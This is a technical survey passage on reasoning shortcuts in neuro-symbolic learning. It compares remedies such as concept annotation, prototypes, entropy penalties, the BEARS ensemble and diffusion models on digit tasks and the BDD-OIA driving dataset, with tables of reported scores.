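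The experiment with shared digits confirmed that the second task helps. When Marconato and colleagues trained models on sums and products together, the digit scores were 99.8 for DeepProbLog, 99.8 for the semantic loss and 98.3 for logic tensor networks. Models trained on sums alone had scored zero, and those trained on products alone had scored between 38 and 78. But the developer has to find extra tasks whose rules separate the confused concepts, and collect labels for each one. The survey lists no test of this remedy on BDD-OIA.

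### Annotating concepts

Concept supervision adds a second term to the training loss that penalizes the model for giving a low probability to an annotated concept value. In the tiny task, annotating the images of 4 also determines how the model reads 5, which leaves six possible maps. If the 3s are annotated too, only the intended map fits.

For an extractor that sees the whole scene, Marconato and colleagues give a formula in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. If n concept vectors share a label and annotations cover ν of them, then

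number of maps that fit = product of n^(n − ν) over all labels.

Under the stop rule with two concepts, three vectors share the label "stop". Suppose annotators mark scenes with only a pedestrian and scenes with only a red light, but none with both. This leaves 3^(3 − 2) = 3 maps, which differ only in whether they map a scene with both to "both", "pedestrian only" or "red light only". A model with the last map would be dangerous in the ambulance, because it would miss a pedestrian at a red light.

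The formula also implies that a full guarantee can require many annotations. With ten yes-or-no hazards and the rule "stop if there is any hazard", 1,023 combinations share the label "stop", and a flexible enough extractor could misread any combination that nobody had annotated. Restricting the extractor reduces the number of annotations needed. If each output could respond only to its own hazard, annotated scenes with a single hazard would be enough.

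Training may not find the correct map even when it is the only one that fits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, a shared reader that gets the 4s, the 9s and all the training sums right must read every digit correctly. Marconato and colleagues annotated those two digits throughout the training set, but the digit score was still only 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for logic tensor networks, and it was 22 for the semantic loss. DeepProbLog didn't learn to recognise the annotated 4s and 9s, so it had not reached the optimum the theory describes.

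Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could annotate concepts much more cheaply than people. A developer could use such a model to label whether each frame shows a pedestrian, then train on those labels. Marconato and colleagues warn that this can add substantial noise. They cite two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, which indicate that such models can fail to identify even some basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still need to measure their errors on the concepts being annotated.

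The harm an error does depends on the rules. If the vision-language model reports an empty road in a scene labelled "stop", its answer contradicts the label, and the developer can discard it automatically. If it reports a red light where there is only a pedestrian, its answer still agrees with the label, so this check misses the error.

Occasional errors of this sort may do little damage. If 10% of the pedestrian-only scenes have the wrong annotation at random, a model that fits the annotations will still give "pedestrian" the higher probability. A consistent error is worse, for example if every pedestrian seen against brake lights at night is annotated "red light". The model would then learn a shortcut from the annotations meant to prevent it. People should therefore check a sample of the annotations, especially for concepts that the rules treat alike.

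### Prototypes from a handful of images

The method proposed by Andolfi and Giunchiglia needs very few annotated images. A network converts each image to a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The average of the points for a concept's annotated images is the concept's prototype. The model then compares a new image with all the prototypes:

p(c | x) = exp(−d(x, c)²) / Σ exp(−d(x, c′)²).

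Here d(x, c) is the distance from the image to the prototype of c, and the sum covers all the mutually exclusive values, such as the ten digits. If the squared distance to the prototype of the digit 3 is 1, to that of the digit 8 is 3, and to the others is very large, the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.88.

Training adjusts the network so that its predictions agree with the rules. If there are enough annotated images to hold some back, training also moves the held-back images closer to the right prototype. The effect of the rules on an image depends on how close it already is to each prototype, so an unlabelled 3 that looks like the annotated 3 tends to move towards the prototype for 3, even if another digit would also give the right sum.

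Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one annotated image per concept can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as annotating every image of those concepts. The proof assumes that the network has already separated the concepts, so that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, though not necessarily the right one. This assumption is plausible for handwritten digits but much stronger for pedestrians, who can appear at any size and anywhere on a crowded street.

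In the experiments, ten annotated images were enough for MNIST-EvenOdd and nine for Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes. For comparison, the researchers pre-trained ordinary networks on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies.

| Concept score (F1) | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, no annotations | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| EvenOdd, pre-training | 55 | 42 | 39 |
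| EvenOdd, prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic, no annotations | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| Kand-Logic, pre-training | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| Kand-Logic, prototypes | 94 | 92 | 90 |

On Kand-Logic, pre-training worked almost as well as prototypes, because examples of the same shape or colour look much alike. Prototypes made a large difference on handwriting, which varies more.

The method becomes much less reliable when a concept has no annotated image. The model then places that concept's prototype at a random position around the average of the known prototypes. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no annotated image and to 42 when two had none.

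### Penalties that need no annotations

Developers don't need annotators if they can penalize a visible symptom of a shortcut, such as using one concept for two different things. The reconstruction penalty mentioned earlier works this way. If the model labels both 2 and 4 as 4, the concept doesn't give the decoder (the network that rebuilds the image) enough information to draw the right digit.

In the tiny task, this requires the four digits to have different values. The value pairs that add up to 9 are {0, 9}, {1, 8}, {2, 7}, {3, 6} and {4, 5}, and those that add up to 5 are {0, 5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each pair in the second list shares a digit with two pairs in the first, so it is compatible with the other three. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, each with 2 × 2 possible orders, so 36 maps remain. They include the shortcut introduced at the start, which reads 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1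 and 4.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, perfect reconstruction would leave only two of the 36 maps that fit. One is the intended map, and the other maps every even digit to an odd one and vice versa. For the parity of three bits, perfect reconstruction would reduce the number from 65,536 to 576 if the network processes all three bits at once. Marconato and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the bits and predict the labels on the parity task. It did both correctly but still learned a shortcut.

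Reconstruction worked less well in practice than in theory. On MNIST-EvenOdd, all three architectures still had digit scores of 0.1 or less, and the label score fell from 85 to 80 for DeepProbLog and from 98 to 76 for logic tensor networks. The guarantee also assumes that the style variables contain no information about the digit. If they contain any, the decoder can draw the right digit even when the concept is wrong. Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for street scenes without further information, such as boxes or outlines that separate each pedestrian from the background.

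Contrastive learning also discourages merged concepts, but it doesn't need a decoder. The developer makes two altered versions of an image, for example by shifting it slightly, and trains the model to predict the same concepts for both and different ones for other images. If this worked perfectly in the tiny task, it would leave the same 36 maps.

There is no proof that contrastive learning reduces shortcuts, and the survey lists no evaluations of it on the standard tasks. The choice of alterations matters, since turning a 6 upside down makes it look like a 9. The training also pushes the concepts of different images apart, which is wrong when the images show the same digit. With ten equally common digits, about one in ten of the other images will show the same digit.

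An entropy penalty is simpler still. The developer averages the predicted concept probabilities over a batch of images and rewards the model for using all the values evenly. This discourages a digit reader from using only three of the ten digits. The penalty can't detect a swap between two equally common concepts, because the swap doesn't change how often the model uses each one.

The penalty also favours predicting rare concepts too often. For a yes-or-no concept, entropy is highest when the model answers "yes" half the time, but only about 1% of BDD-OIA scenes have a person marked as an obstacle. The imbalance is milder on MNIST-EvenOdd, where each digit appears in one or two of the eight training sums. On that dataset, the penalty raised the digit score of logic tensor networks from 0.3 to 54 but reduced their label score from 98 to 82. It didn't improve the digit scores of the other two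 architectures.

Smoothing prevents the extractor from becoming too confident. Suppose no concept may have a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and the model with swapped names sees a pedestrian. It gives "red light" 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.1, so the true combination gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the concept loss is 4.6. Without the limit, the loss could grow indefinitely. Smoothing can therefore reduce the shortcut risk defined earlier, but the most probable concepts in this example are still wrong. Marconato and colleagues also note that smoothing still allows an even mixture of two concept vectors that both give the right label.

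Abductive learning searches for concepts that explain the known label, and one version of it has a similar effect. The search normally prefers explanations close to the network's current prediction, so it can reinforce a mistake. According to the survey, Yang and colleagues showed that treating all explanations as equally close lowers the risk.

The search isn't guaranteed to recover the true concepts. Suppose it picks at random among the three explanations for "stop". Pedestrians appear in two of them, as do red lights, so on average the network would learn to give each a probability of 2/3. The true combination "pedestrian only" then gets 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, and the concept loss is 1.5. The network avoids confident mistakes, but it hasn't learned to tell pedestrians from red lights.

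### Changing the network and the form of the rules

Processing each object separately prevents the model from attributing one object's concepts to another. As described earlier, this removed all the shortcuts in full digit addition and in the parity task. It removes none in the tiny addition task, because no digit appears twice there, so using the same reader for both digits imposes no extra condition. A network that sees both digits at once has 10 × 6 = 60 maps, the same number as one that processes them separately.

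Separate processing helps when the data contain repeated digits. With the additional sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, a shared reader has only one possible map left, but a network that sees both digits has 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 maps. New data and separate processing therefore work best together. Separate processing wasn't enough on MNIST-EvenOdd, where some combinations are missing, or on Kand-Logic.

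Separating the objects in a photograph is harder because a developer would need boxes around pedestrians and traffic lights, either from annotators or from an object detector that makes its own mistakes. Giving each concept its own network doesn't separate the objects if every network still receives the whole frame, since the "red light" network could learn to respond to pedestrians.

Takemura and Inoue propose a different change, published in July 2026, which concerns how the rules reach the network. Their method, differentiable logic programming, converts the rules to a matrix with one row per rule, whose entries mark the facts that the rule mentions. Multiplying this matrix by the network's outputs evaluates all the rules at once. If a rule has n conditions with truth values w₁ to wₙ, the result is

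max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

Two conditions that are each 0.9 true have a combined truth of 0.8, while two that are each 0.5 true have a combined truth of 0. A separate output becomes true when a rule is broken, and training pushes it towards zero. Takemura and Inoue argue that this links a broken rule directly to the prediction responsible for it, and makes it harder to satisfy the rules with half-true concepts.

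They tested the method on the task described earlier, in which a model must learn to recognise a 6 from the rule about upside-down 9s. It recognised 92% of the sixes, while DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss recognised none. When the missing digit was 9, it recognised 66% of the nines. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, it recognised only 42% of the sixes when 6 was missing and 19% of the nines when 9 was missing. DeepStochLog did better in three of these four tests.

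The evidence from the four-sum task, MNIST-Half, is harder to interpret. These are the digit accuracies as the researchers added more sums:

| Training sums | Differentiable logic programming | NeurASP, pairs listed | NeurASP, general addition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 68% | 97% | 41% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 82% | 99% | 99% |
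| Plus all three | 99.5% | 99% | 99.5% |

Once the data include 0 + 2, only the intended map fits. No shortcuts remain to be excluded, so the improvements below that row must come from easier training. The two versions of NeurASP show that the form of the rules can matter as much as the data. With the same five sums, NeurASP reached 97% when the rules listed the digit pairs allowed for each sum, but 41% when they stated the general addition rule.

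The published rules for Takemura and Inoue's own method assign one pair of digits to each sum. For example, a sum of 5 requires the first digit to be 2 and the second to be 3. DeepProbLog receives only the general rule for addition. If the method used the published rules, the comparison would be unfair, because naming the pair amounts to annotating the digits. The original task would also have no shortcuts, but the method scored 41% on it, as a model with a shortcut would. Takemura and Inoue describe the printed rules as illustrations, so the actual encoding may have been different.

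The method did worse than DeepProbLog at adding digits modulo 9. With 25,600 training examples, it identified 64% of the digits, compared with DeepProbLog's 90%. It was much faster, though, taking about two and a half minutes instead of 52. All these experiments used handwritten digits, so they don't show whether the method would help with photographs.

### Results on driving scenes

The remedies are much less effective on BDD-OIA. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with and without an entropy penalty and concept annotations. The table also includes the extractor described earlier, which learned only from annotations, and Sawada and Nakamura's concept bottleneck model, which learns some unnamed concepts and doesn't use the written rules.

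| F1 score on BDD-OIA | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71 | 39 |
| With entropy penalty | 72 | 48 |
| With annotated concepts | 68 | 61 |
| With both | 68 | 62 |
| Extractor trained on annotations, rules applied afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| Concept bottleneck without written rules | 71 | 62 |

The entropy penalty is worth using here, since it improved the concepts by nine points without lowering performance on actions or requiring annotations. But the model still mapped all the scenes with certain actions to a single combination of concepts. Annotations improved the concepts more but lowered performance on actions by three points.

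Even with annotations, the concept score stayed close to that of the extractor trained on annotations alone, so adding the rules and action labels did little for concept quality. Some of the remaining error comes from the faulty left-turn annotations described earlier. The predicted concepts for left turns still collapsed after training on those annotations. The concept bottleneck matched or exceeded the annotated versions of DeepProbLog on both scores, but it doesn't guarantee that its actions obey the rules.

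Prototypes also did less well than on digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images, which takes 126 × 21 = 2,646 yes-or-no judgements, compared with more than 330,000 for the full training set. The concept score rose from 8 to 16, but the standard deviations were 13 and 15, so the improvement could be chance. The collapse score fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, which means the model used many more combinations of concepts. (Their version of DeepProbLog started from a much lower concept score than the one in the table, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.)

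Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained an ordinary DeepProbLog model on the same annotated images, with a separate network for each concept. As they added more frames without concept annotations, its concept score fell and its collapse score rose. The action labels on these extra frames apparently led the model to learn shortcuts rather than follow the few annotations it had. The prototype model was less affected.

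In the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the four versions of abductive learning got 77% to 85% of the concepts right, compared with 58% for DeepProbLog. Accuracy alone can't show that abductive learning found the right concepts, because most concepts are absent from most scenes. By the annotation counts that Marconato and colleagues reproduce, a model that answered "no" to every concept would be right at least 83% of the time. The survey lists abductive learning among the remedies that don't prevent shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

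### Which remedies combine and which conflict

Two remedies help each other when they exclude different maps. The tiny addition task shows this for every pair of the following conditions, all added to the original sums:

| Maps that fit | Alone | With distinct digits | With comparison label | With product label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct digits | 36 | – | 9 | 4 |
| Comparison label | 15 | 9 | – | 1 |
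| Product label | 4 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Annotated 4s | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Requiring distinct digits excludes none of the three shortcuts that remain under the product label, because they only swap digits. The comparison label excludes those swaps. In the stop task, reconstruction similarly excludes shortcuts that annotation leaves. If annotators have marked the scenes with only one hazard, three maps remain, but two of them assign scenes with both hazards a combination already used for a single-hazard scene. Perfect reconstruction would exclude those two and leave the intended map.

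Combinations also helped on MNIST-EvenOdd, where each remedy had mostly failed on its own. These are the digit scores that Marconato and colleagues report when they annotated the 4s and 9s:

| Added to the annotations | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 22 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 62 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 88 | 42 | 99 |
| Both | 96 | 47 | 99 |

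A likely explanation is that the entropy penalty stops the model from settling on a shortcut that uses only three digits, and the annotations can then determine the names. Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the experiment and got 96, 31 and 98 for annotations with the entropy penalty. Prototypes scored as well or better with ten annotated images. Annotating every 4 and 9 in the 6,720 training pairs of the 2023 experiment takes about 3,400 annotations, if all the sums are equally common.

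The semantic loss, by contrast, did best with annotations and reconstruction, and adding the entropy penalty reduced its score from 62 to 47. In these experiments, the model predicted labels with an additional neural layer, which could learn to produce correct sums from wrong digits. A combination that works for one architecture may therefore not work for another.

Some remedies have incompatible aims. Strong smoothing keeps the model uncertain, while concept supervision rewards certainty about the annotated values and reconstruction needs concepts that carry as much information as possible. Marconato and colleagues note that no model can fully satisfy these opposing aims. Annotations can also contradict the labels under the rules, as they do for left turns in BDD-OIA.

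Each additional penalty needs a weight, and choosing the weights is difficult without annotated concepts. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers chose settings first by label score and then by how small the penalties became on validation data. A model that has learned a shortcut can do well on both measures. Even a few annotated validation scenes would let a developer choose by concept quality instead.

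Another useful combination is to prevent concepts from merging and then rename them. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where only two of the maps that fit keep all ten digits distinct, a few annotated images of a single digit would show which of the two the model has learned. For a driving model, the survey recommends first annotating the concepts that would be dangerous to confuse, such as pedestrians and red lights, rather than the exact type of obstacle in the road. After that, a developer can use the model's uncertainty to choose what to annotate, provided the model is uncertain about the concepts it has confused.

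## Models that report which concepts are unreliable

Some shortcuts may still fit the labels after a developer has tried every practical remedy. The model can then give low confidence to the concepts those shortcuts affect, which warns people not to rely on those concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* calls such a model shortcut-aware and sets three requirements. The model should be confident only in concepts that the labels determine, its label predictions should stay accurate, and building it shouldn't require expensive concept annotations.

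Ordinary predictors fail the first requirement. For example, a self-driving car's model that swaps the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" can assign 99% probability to a red light when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

### Mixing the remaining shortcuts

An aware model spreads its probability over several concept maps that fit the labels. If α₁ to αₘ are those maps, the model's prediction for a scene g is

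p(c | g) = Σ λᵢ · 1{αᵢ(g) = c},

where the weights λᵢ are positive and sum to 1. As explained earlier, every such mixture still gives the correct label, because each of its maps does.

Under the stop rule with two concepts, 27 maps fit. If all 27 get equal weight, the model is certain about empty roads, because every map labels them as empty. In each of the other three kinds of scene, it gives a probability of one third each to "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both". A passenger would see 67% for a pedestrian, 67% for a red light and 100% for "stop".

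Mixing only three of the 27 maps gives the same result, if they are the intended map and the two that rotate the three stopping combinations. Marconato and colleagues' survey uses an example with only two maps, one that labels both hazards "red light" and one that labels both "pedestrian". The average of the two maps gives uncertain predictions for both concepts but confident, correct predictions for green lights. That confidence is justified only if the rules use green lights, as the full BDD-OIA rules do. The simplified stop rule doesn't use them, so an aware model's predictions for green lights should be uncertain too.

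The ambulance must stop only for pedestrians. With the equal mixture, the aware model assigns a 67% probability to a pedestrian whenever there is any hazard, so the ambulance now stops for pedestrians but also at red lights, which the emergency rule was meant to let it pass. However, the developer can see from the model's low confidence which concepts need work.

### BEARS: an ensemble trained to disagree

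BEARS builds a mixture by training several concept extractors one after another and averaging their predictions. The first learns in the usual way. Each later extractor, number t, maximises

log pₜ(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ(c | x) ‖ p̄ₜ(c | x)) + γ₂ · H(pₜ(c | x)).

The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards concept predictions that differ from p̄ₜ, the average prediction of the first t extractors, including the new one. H is the entropy of the new extractor's predictions, and the developer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

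Suppose the first extractor has swapped the names, so when shown a pedestrian it predicts "red light only" with certainty. If the second extractor does the same, the KL term is zero. If it instead predicts "pedestrian only" with certainty, the term is ln 2, or 0.69. Both predictions lead to "stop", so the label term is the same and training favours the disagreement. The KL term cannot exceed ln t because the new extractor is part of the average, which limits the reward for disagreement.

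The two added terms come from the fact that the entropy of the members' average distribution equals their average KL divergence from it plus their average individual entropy. An ensemble can therefore be uncertain because its members disagree or because each member's own prediction is uncertain. The KL term alone was enough for handwritten digits, so the researchers set γ₂ to zero. On BDD-OIA and the coloured-shapes task Kandinsky, it did not produce a wide enough range of shortcuts.

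Suppose two of five extractors predict "pedestrian only" and three predict "red light only". The average gives these combinations probabilities of 40% and 60%, and "stop" still gets 100%. If all five predict "neither" for an empty road, the average gives "neither" 100%. Entropy rises only where the extractors disagree or where individual extractors split their probability between combinations.

In theory, an ensemble may need one member for each map that fits. The researchers used five for most tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

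### Calibration on digits and driving scenes

Researchers usually measure awareness by expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. A low error means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, even if many of its concepts are wrong. For example, a model that is 50% confident and right half the time has an error of zero.

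On MNIST-Half, the digit task with four training sums, the BEARS experiments compared five ways of making DeepProbLog less overconfident:

| Calibration error (%) | Concepts, training sums | Concepts, unseen sums | Labels, training sums | Labels, unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69 | 87 | 2 | 92 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 69 | 86 | 2 | 91 |
| With Laplace approximation | 65 | 82 | 6 | 87 |
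| With probabilistic concept bottleneck | 64 | 80 | 7 | 86 |
| With deep ensemble | 64 | 77 | 1 | 83 |
| With BEARS | 37 | 38 | 9 | 39 |

All six versions got at least 98% of the training sums and about 43% of their digits right. On unseen sums, they got 6% of the labels right. BEARS made the model much less confident in its wrong answers, but it did not correct the digits and it slightly worsened label calibration on familiar sums. Concept calibration on the training sums improved about as much for the semantic loss (from 71 to 38) and logic tensor networks (from 70 to 36).

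The other methods are standard approximations to Bayesian inference or are related to it. Bayesian inference averages over many plausible networks. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons at prediction time, and the Laplace approximation varies the weights around one trained solution. If that solution classifies a 2 as a 3, most nearby networks probably do too. The probabilistic bottleneck predicts a normal distribution for each concept. A deep ensemble trains networks from different random starting points, so it can find different shortcuts. But the version in this comparison encouraged diversity without using the rules.

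The ensemble was uncertain about every digit value except 0. A prediction of 1 is unreliable because one of the two shortcuts also classifies 3 as 1, even though the training sums force a model to classify every image of a 1 correctly. Neither shortcut classifies any other digit as 0.

On BDD-OIA, the results for DeepProbLog were:

| | Action score (F1) | Concept score (F1) | Concept calibration error (%) |
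|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 72 | 34 | 84 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 72 | 34 | 83 |
| With Laplace approximation | 67 | 34 | 85 |
| With probabilistic concept bottleneck | 68 | 42 | 68 |
| With deep ensemble | 72 | 35 | 79 |
| With BEARS | 70 | 42 | 58 |

BEARS scored two points lower on actions and eight points higher on concepts. Calibration error on the concepts relevant to each action fell from 75 to 14 for moving forward and stopping, from 79 to 10 for right turns, and from 59 to 2 for left turns.

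The absolute errors are hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy. A model that is certain of every digit and gets 43% right should have an error of 57, not 69. An error of 84 on yes-or-no concepts would normally mean most answers were wrong, but Yang and colleagues' DeepProbLog model got 58% of the BDD-OIA concepts right. The experimenters may have calculated confidence or accuracy in another way. Comparisons between methods are more reliable, and a later study also found a large reduction in error on BDD-OIA, from 39 to 16.

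### Why independent predictions prevent awareness

Developers usually have the extractor predict each concept independently because this speeds up the calculation of label probabilities, but such an extractor can't represent some mixtures of shortcuts. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved that training pushes such extractors towards overconfidence. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) studied the link to shortcuts in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*.

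The main example is XOR on two handwritten bits, with the same reader used for both images. Only the correct reading and the one that flips every bit fit the labels. Given images of a 1 and a 0, an aware model should assign a probability of 0.5 to the pair (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1), so each image is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. But if the model predicts the two bits independently, each of the four pairs gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the wrong label, the correct label gets a probability of only 0.5. Such a model can be certain of the correct label only if it commits to one reading.

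In the experiment, all 20 runs with independent predictions learned the labels. Eleven learned the flip and nine learned the correct digits. Both groups were highly confident.

Van Krieken and colleagues also prove a general condition that must hold for an independent extractor to mix a set of shortcuts, with or without the intended map. A scene's confusion set contains every concept vector to which these maps send the scene. An independent extractor can mix the maps only if every confusion set consists of all the vectors obtained by fixing some concepts and leaving the rest free. For a scene with only a pedestrian, the stop rule's confusion set has three vectors. Fixing yes-or-no concepts always leaves one, two or four, so an independent extractor cannot mix these maps. It can still be unsure about a concept that the rule ignores, such as the green light, because both of its values are free.

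BEARS can represent these mixtures because an average of independent extractors is not independent. DeepProbLog can also represent dependent concepts if a developer adds auxiliary variables to the program, but the standard benchmark programs don't include them.

Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence was not a problem, using a task in which a more flexible model learned worse concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task has no shortcuts. Its label is 0 only when both bits are 1, so a shared reader learns what a 1 looks like from those pairs and can work out the 0s. Van Krieken and colleagues compared three kinds of extractor on both tasks. The joint model chooses among the four pairs directly, and the sequential model predicts the first bit, then uses it to predict the second. They trained each extractor with the ordinary loss and with one that rewards spreading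 probability evenly over all pairs with the correct label.

| Extractor and loss | XOR: labels right | XOR: concept calibration error | Task without shortcuts: concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.8% | 55% | 99.9% |
| Independent, even | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| Joint, ordinary | 99.7% | 45% | 69% |
| Joint, even | 99.7% | 7% | 76% |
| Sequential, ordinary | 99.9% | 55% | 99.9% |
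| Sequential, even | 99.9% | 10% | 89% |

The joint and sequential models remained overconfident on XOR with the ordinary loss, so flexibility alone was not enough. No combination of model and loss did best on both tasks. The even loss suits XOR because both pairs with the correct label are possible readings. In the other task, three pairs share the label 1, and the even loss rewards uncertainty among them even though the full dataset determines the digits. The joint model also treats the four pairs as unrelated classes, so it can't transfer what it learns about a 1 from one pair to another.

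### Predicting concepts in stages

A single model can represent dependent concepts if it predicts them in stages. The model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) starts with every concept hidden. At each step, a network takes the image and the concepts revealed so far as input, predicts the hidden concepts independently of one another, and reveals some of them.

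For the images of a 1 and a 0, the network might start by revealing the first bit, as 1 or 0 with equal probability. It can then predict with certainty that the second bit is the opposite of the first. Repeated runs produce (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, and the label is always correct. Revealing both bits in the same step would bring back the original problem.

The training loss has three parts. The first trains the model to restore hidden parts of concept vectors that it has generated to fit the known label. The second rewards concept predictions that lead to the correct label, and the third rewards variety among the generated vectors. To predict a label, the model generates many concept vectors, applies the rules to each and takes the most common result.

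| | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: concepts right | 43% | 43% | 71% |
| MNIST-Half: concept calibration error | 69% | 37% | 5% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: concepts right | 0.4% | 0.5% | 20% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: concept calibration error | 81% | 29% | 3% |
| BDD-OIA: action score (F1) | 64 | 61 | 62 |
| BDD-OIA: concept score (F1) | 10 | 19 | 18 |
| BDD-OIA: concept calibration error | 39% | 16% | 19% |

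The digit results are for a version that rewards variety only among concept vectors consistent with the label. A simpler version, which ignores the label, got 79% of the MNIST-Half digits right, but its calibration error was 38%, no better than BEARS's. Labels alone can't explain the higher digit accuracy in either version, because three maps fit the MNIST-Half labels equally well. The network or its training must have favoured the correct digits, and may not do so on other tasks.

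BEARS had a lower calibration error than the diffusion model on BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues say in the survey that the diffusion model is calibrated as well as BEARS or better, but this doesn't hold for real driving scenes.

The diffusion model has an advantage on large problems. In one test, it estimated the cost of crossing each cell of a 30-by-30 map from an image, given only the lowest-cost path as a label. It found a lowest-cost path 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the best earlier method. The approach still needs either rules that compile into a compact circuit or labels that split into separate parts, and its performance depended heavily on how its three losses were weighted.

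*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) keeps predictions independent but changes the training objective, adding a soft constraint based on general knowledge about how concepts relate. This could help a model choose between maps that are consistent with the labels, but independent predictions would still prevent it from representing most mixtures of the remaining maps.

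### Using uncertainty to choose annotations

An aware model can help annotators choose the most useful images to annotate. Under the stop rule, the labels already determine the concepts in images of empty roads. If 90% of the images show empty roads, about nine in ten annotations of randomly chosen images would add no information. The equal mixture of all 27 maps is uncertain only about the other scenes, so annotators could use its uncertainty to select them.

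The BEARS experiments tested this on Kandinsky. The researchers first trained DeepProbLog with annotations for ten red squares, which was enough for it to predict the labels well through a shortcut. They then repeatedly chose the ten objects with the highest concept entropy and revealed their shapes and colours. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 objects, out of about 36,000 in the training set. With random choices, it levelled off at around 75%. Choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, because the model was confident about both right and wrong concepts.

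The experiment doesn't show how many annotations this saves, because neither alternative reached 90%. The researchers had also cut out each object beforehand, so an annotator only had to name one shape and one colour. A street scene would take more work per image, and neither the BEARS experiments nor the diffusion model experiments tested this kind of annotation on BDD-OIA.

### Agreement is not proof

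Several models can agree on wrong concepts if they have all learned the same shortcut. Suppose a developer trains five ordinary networks on XOR, and each has a 55% chance of learning the flip, as in the experiment above. All five will agree about 7% of the time, and in almost three quarters of those cases they will agree on the flipped digits.

BEARS makes such agreement less likely but can't rule it out. The members tended to converge on one shortcut when the weights γ₁ and γ₂ were too low. Setting the weights too high made the members differ, but they could then fit the labels poorly. A developer without annotations can check label accuracy and disagreement, but not whether the ensemble has missed an important shortcut. On BDD-OIA, 20 members represent very few of the maps that fit. The members could disagree about traffic lights and still all attach the same wrong meaning to "rider".

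An ensemble's training time grows at least in proportion to its number of members. On MNIST-Half, a training step for the fifth member took more than six times as long as one for ordinary DeepProbLog, because it compared the new predictions with those of the earlier members. The diffusion model avoids training an ensemble but must generate many concept vectors for each prediction.

### Sets of possible concepts

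A probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian" can be hard for a user to interpret. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) propose giving users a list of possibilities instead. Their method, COCOCO, uses conformal prediction, which uses annotated examples to set a threshold so that the list contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

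COCOCO makes a list of possible concept vectors and a list of possible labels, then removes entries from each that are inconsistent with the other. If the concept list contains "pedestrian only" and "red light only", and the label list contains "stop" and "go", it removes "go" because neither concept vector allows it. If the rules are correct and each original list has 90% coverage, both revised lists contain the true answer at least 80% of the time, because each original list misses it at most 10% of the time.

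The guarantee holds even for a model with a shortcut. If the model often gives the true concept a very low probability in the annotated examples, the threshold adjusts and the lists grow longer. Unlike BEARS, COCOCO needs concept annotations. To reach 90% coverage for all 21 BDD-OIA concepts together, its basic construction allows each list to miss its concept less than 0.5% of the time. This takes at least 209 annotated examples per concept; with fewer, the lists must include every value. Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a construction based on e-values, a statistical measure of evidence, that avoids dividing the permitted error among the concepts.

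The coverage is an average over scenes like those in the annotated sample. If pedestrians appear in only 1% of those scenes, a list could omit every pedestrian and still meet a 90% target.

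## Correct answers and sound reasoning in language models

A language model has no fixed list of concepts and no prewritten rules, so the counts of reasoning shortcuts don't apply to it directly. But it often writes out steps before its answer, and readers tend to treat those steps as the reason for the answer, as they would a neuro-symbolic predictor's concepts. The answer can be right even if the steps are wrong or played no part in producing it.

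### Language models as concept extractors

The language-model system most like a neuro-symbolic predictor is a hybrid in which a developer prompts the model to name the concepts in an input and a hand-written program derives the label from them. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared such hybrids with networks trained through the program in the usual way, from labels alone. On a task where the program identified a plant from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf, the best trained system beat the best prompted one by 31 percentage points.

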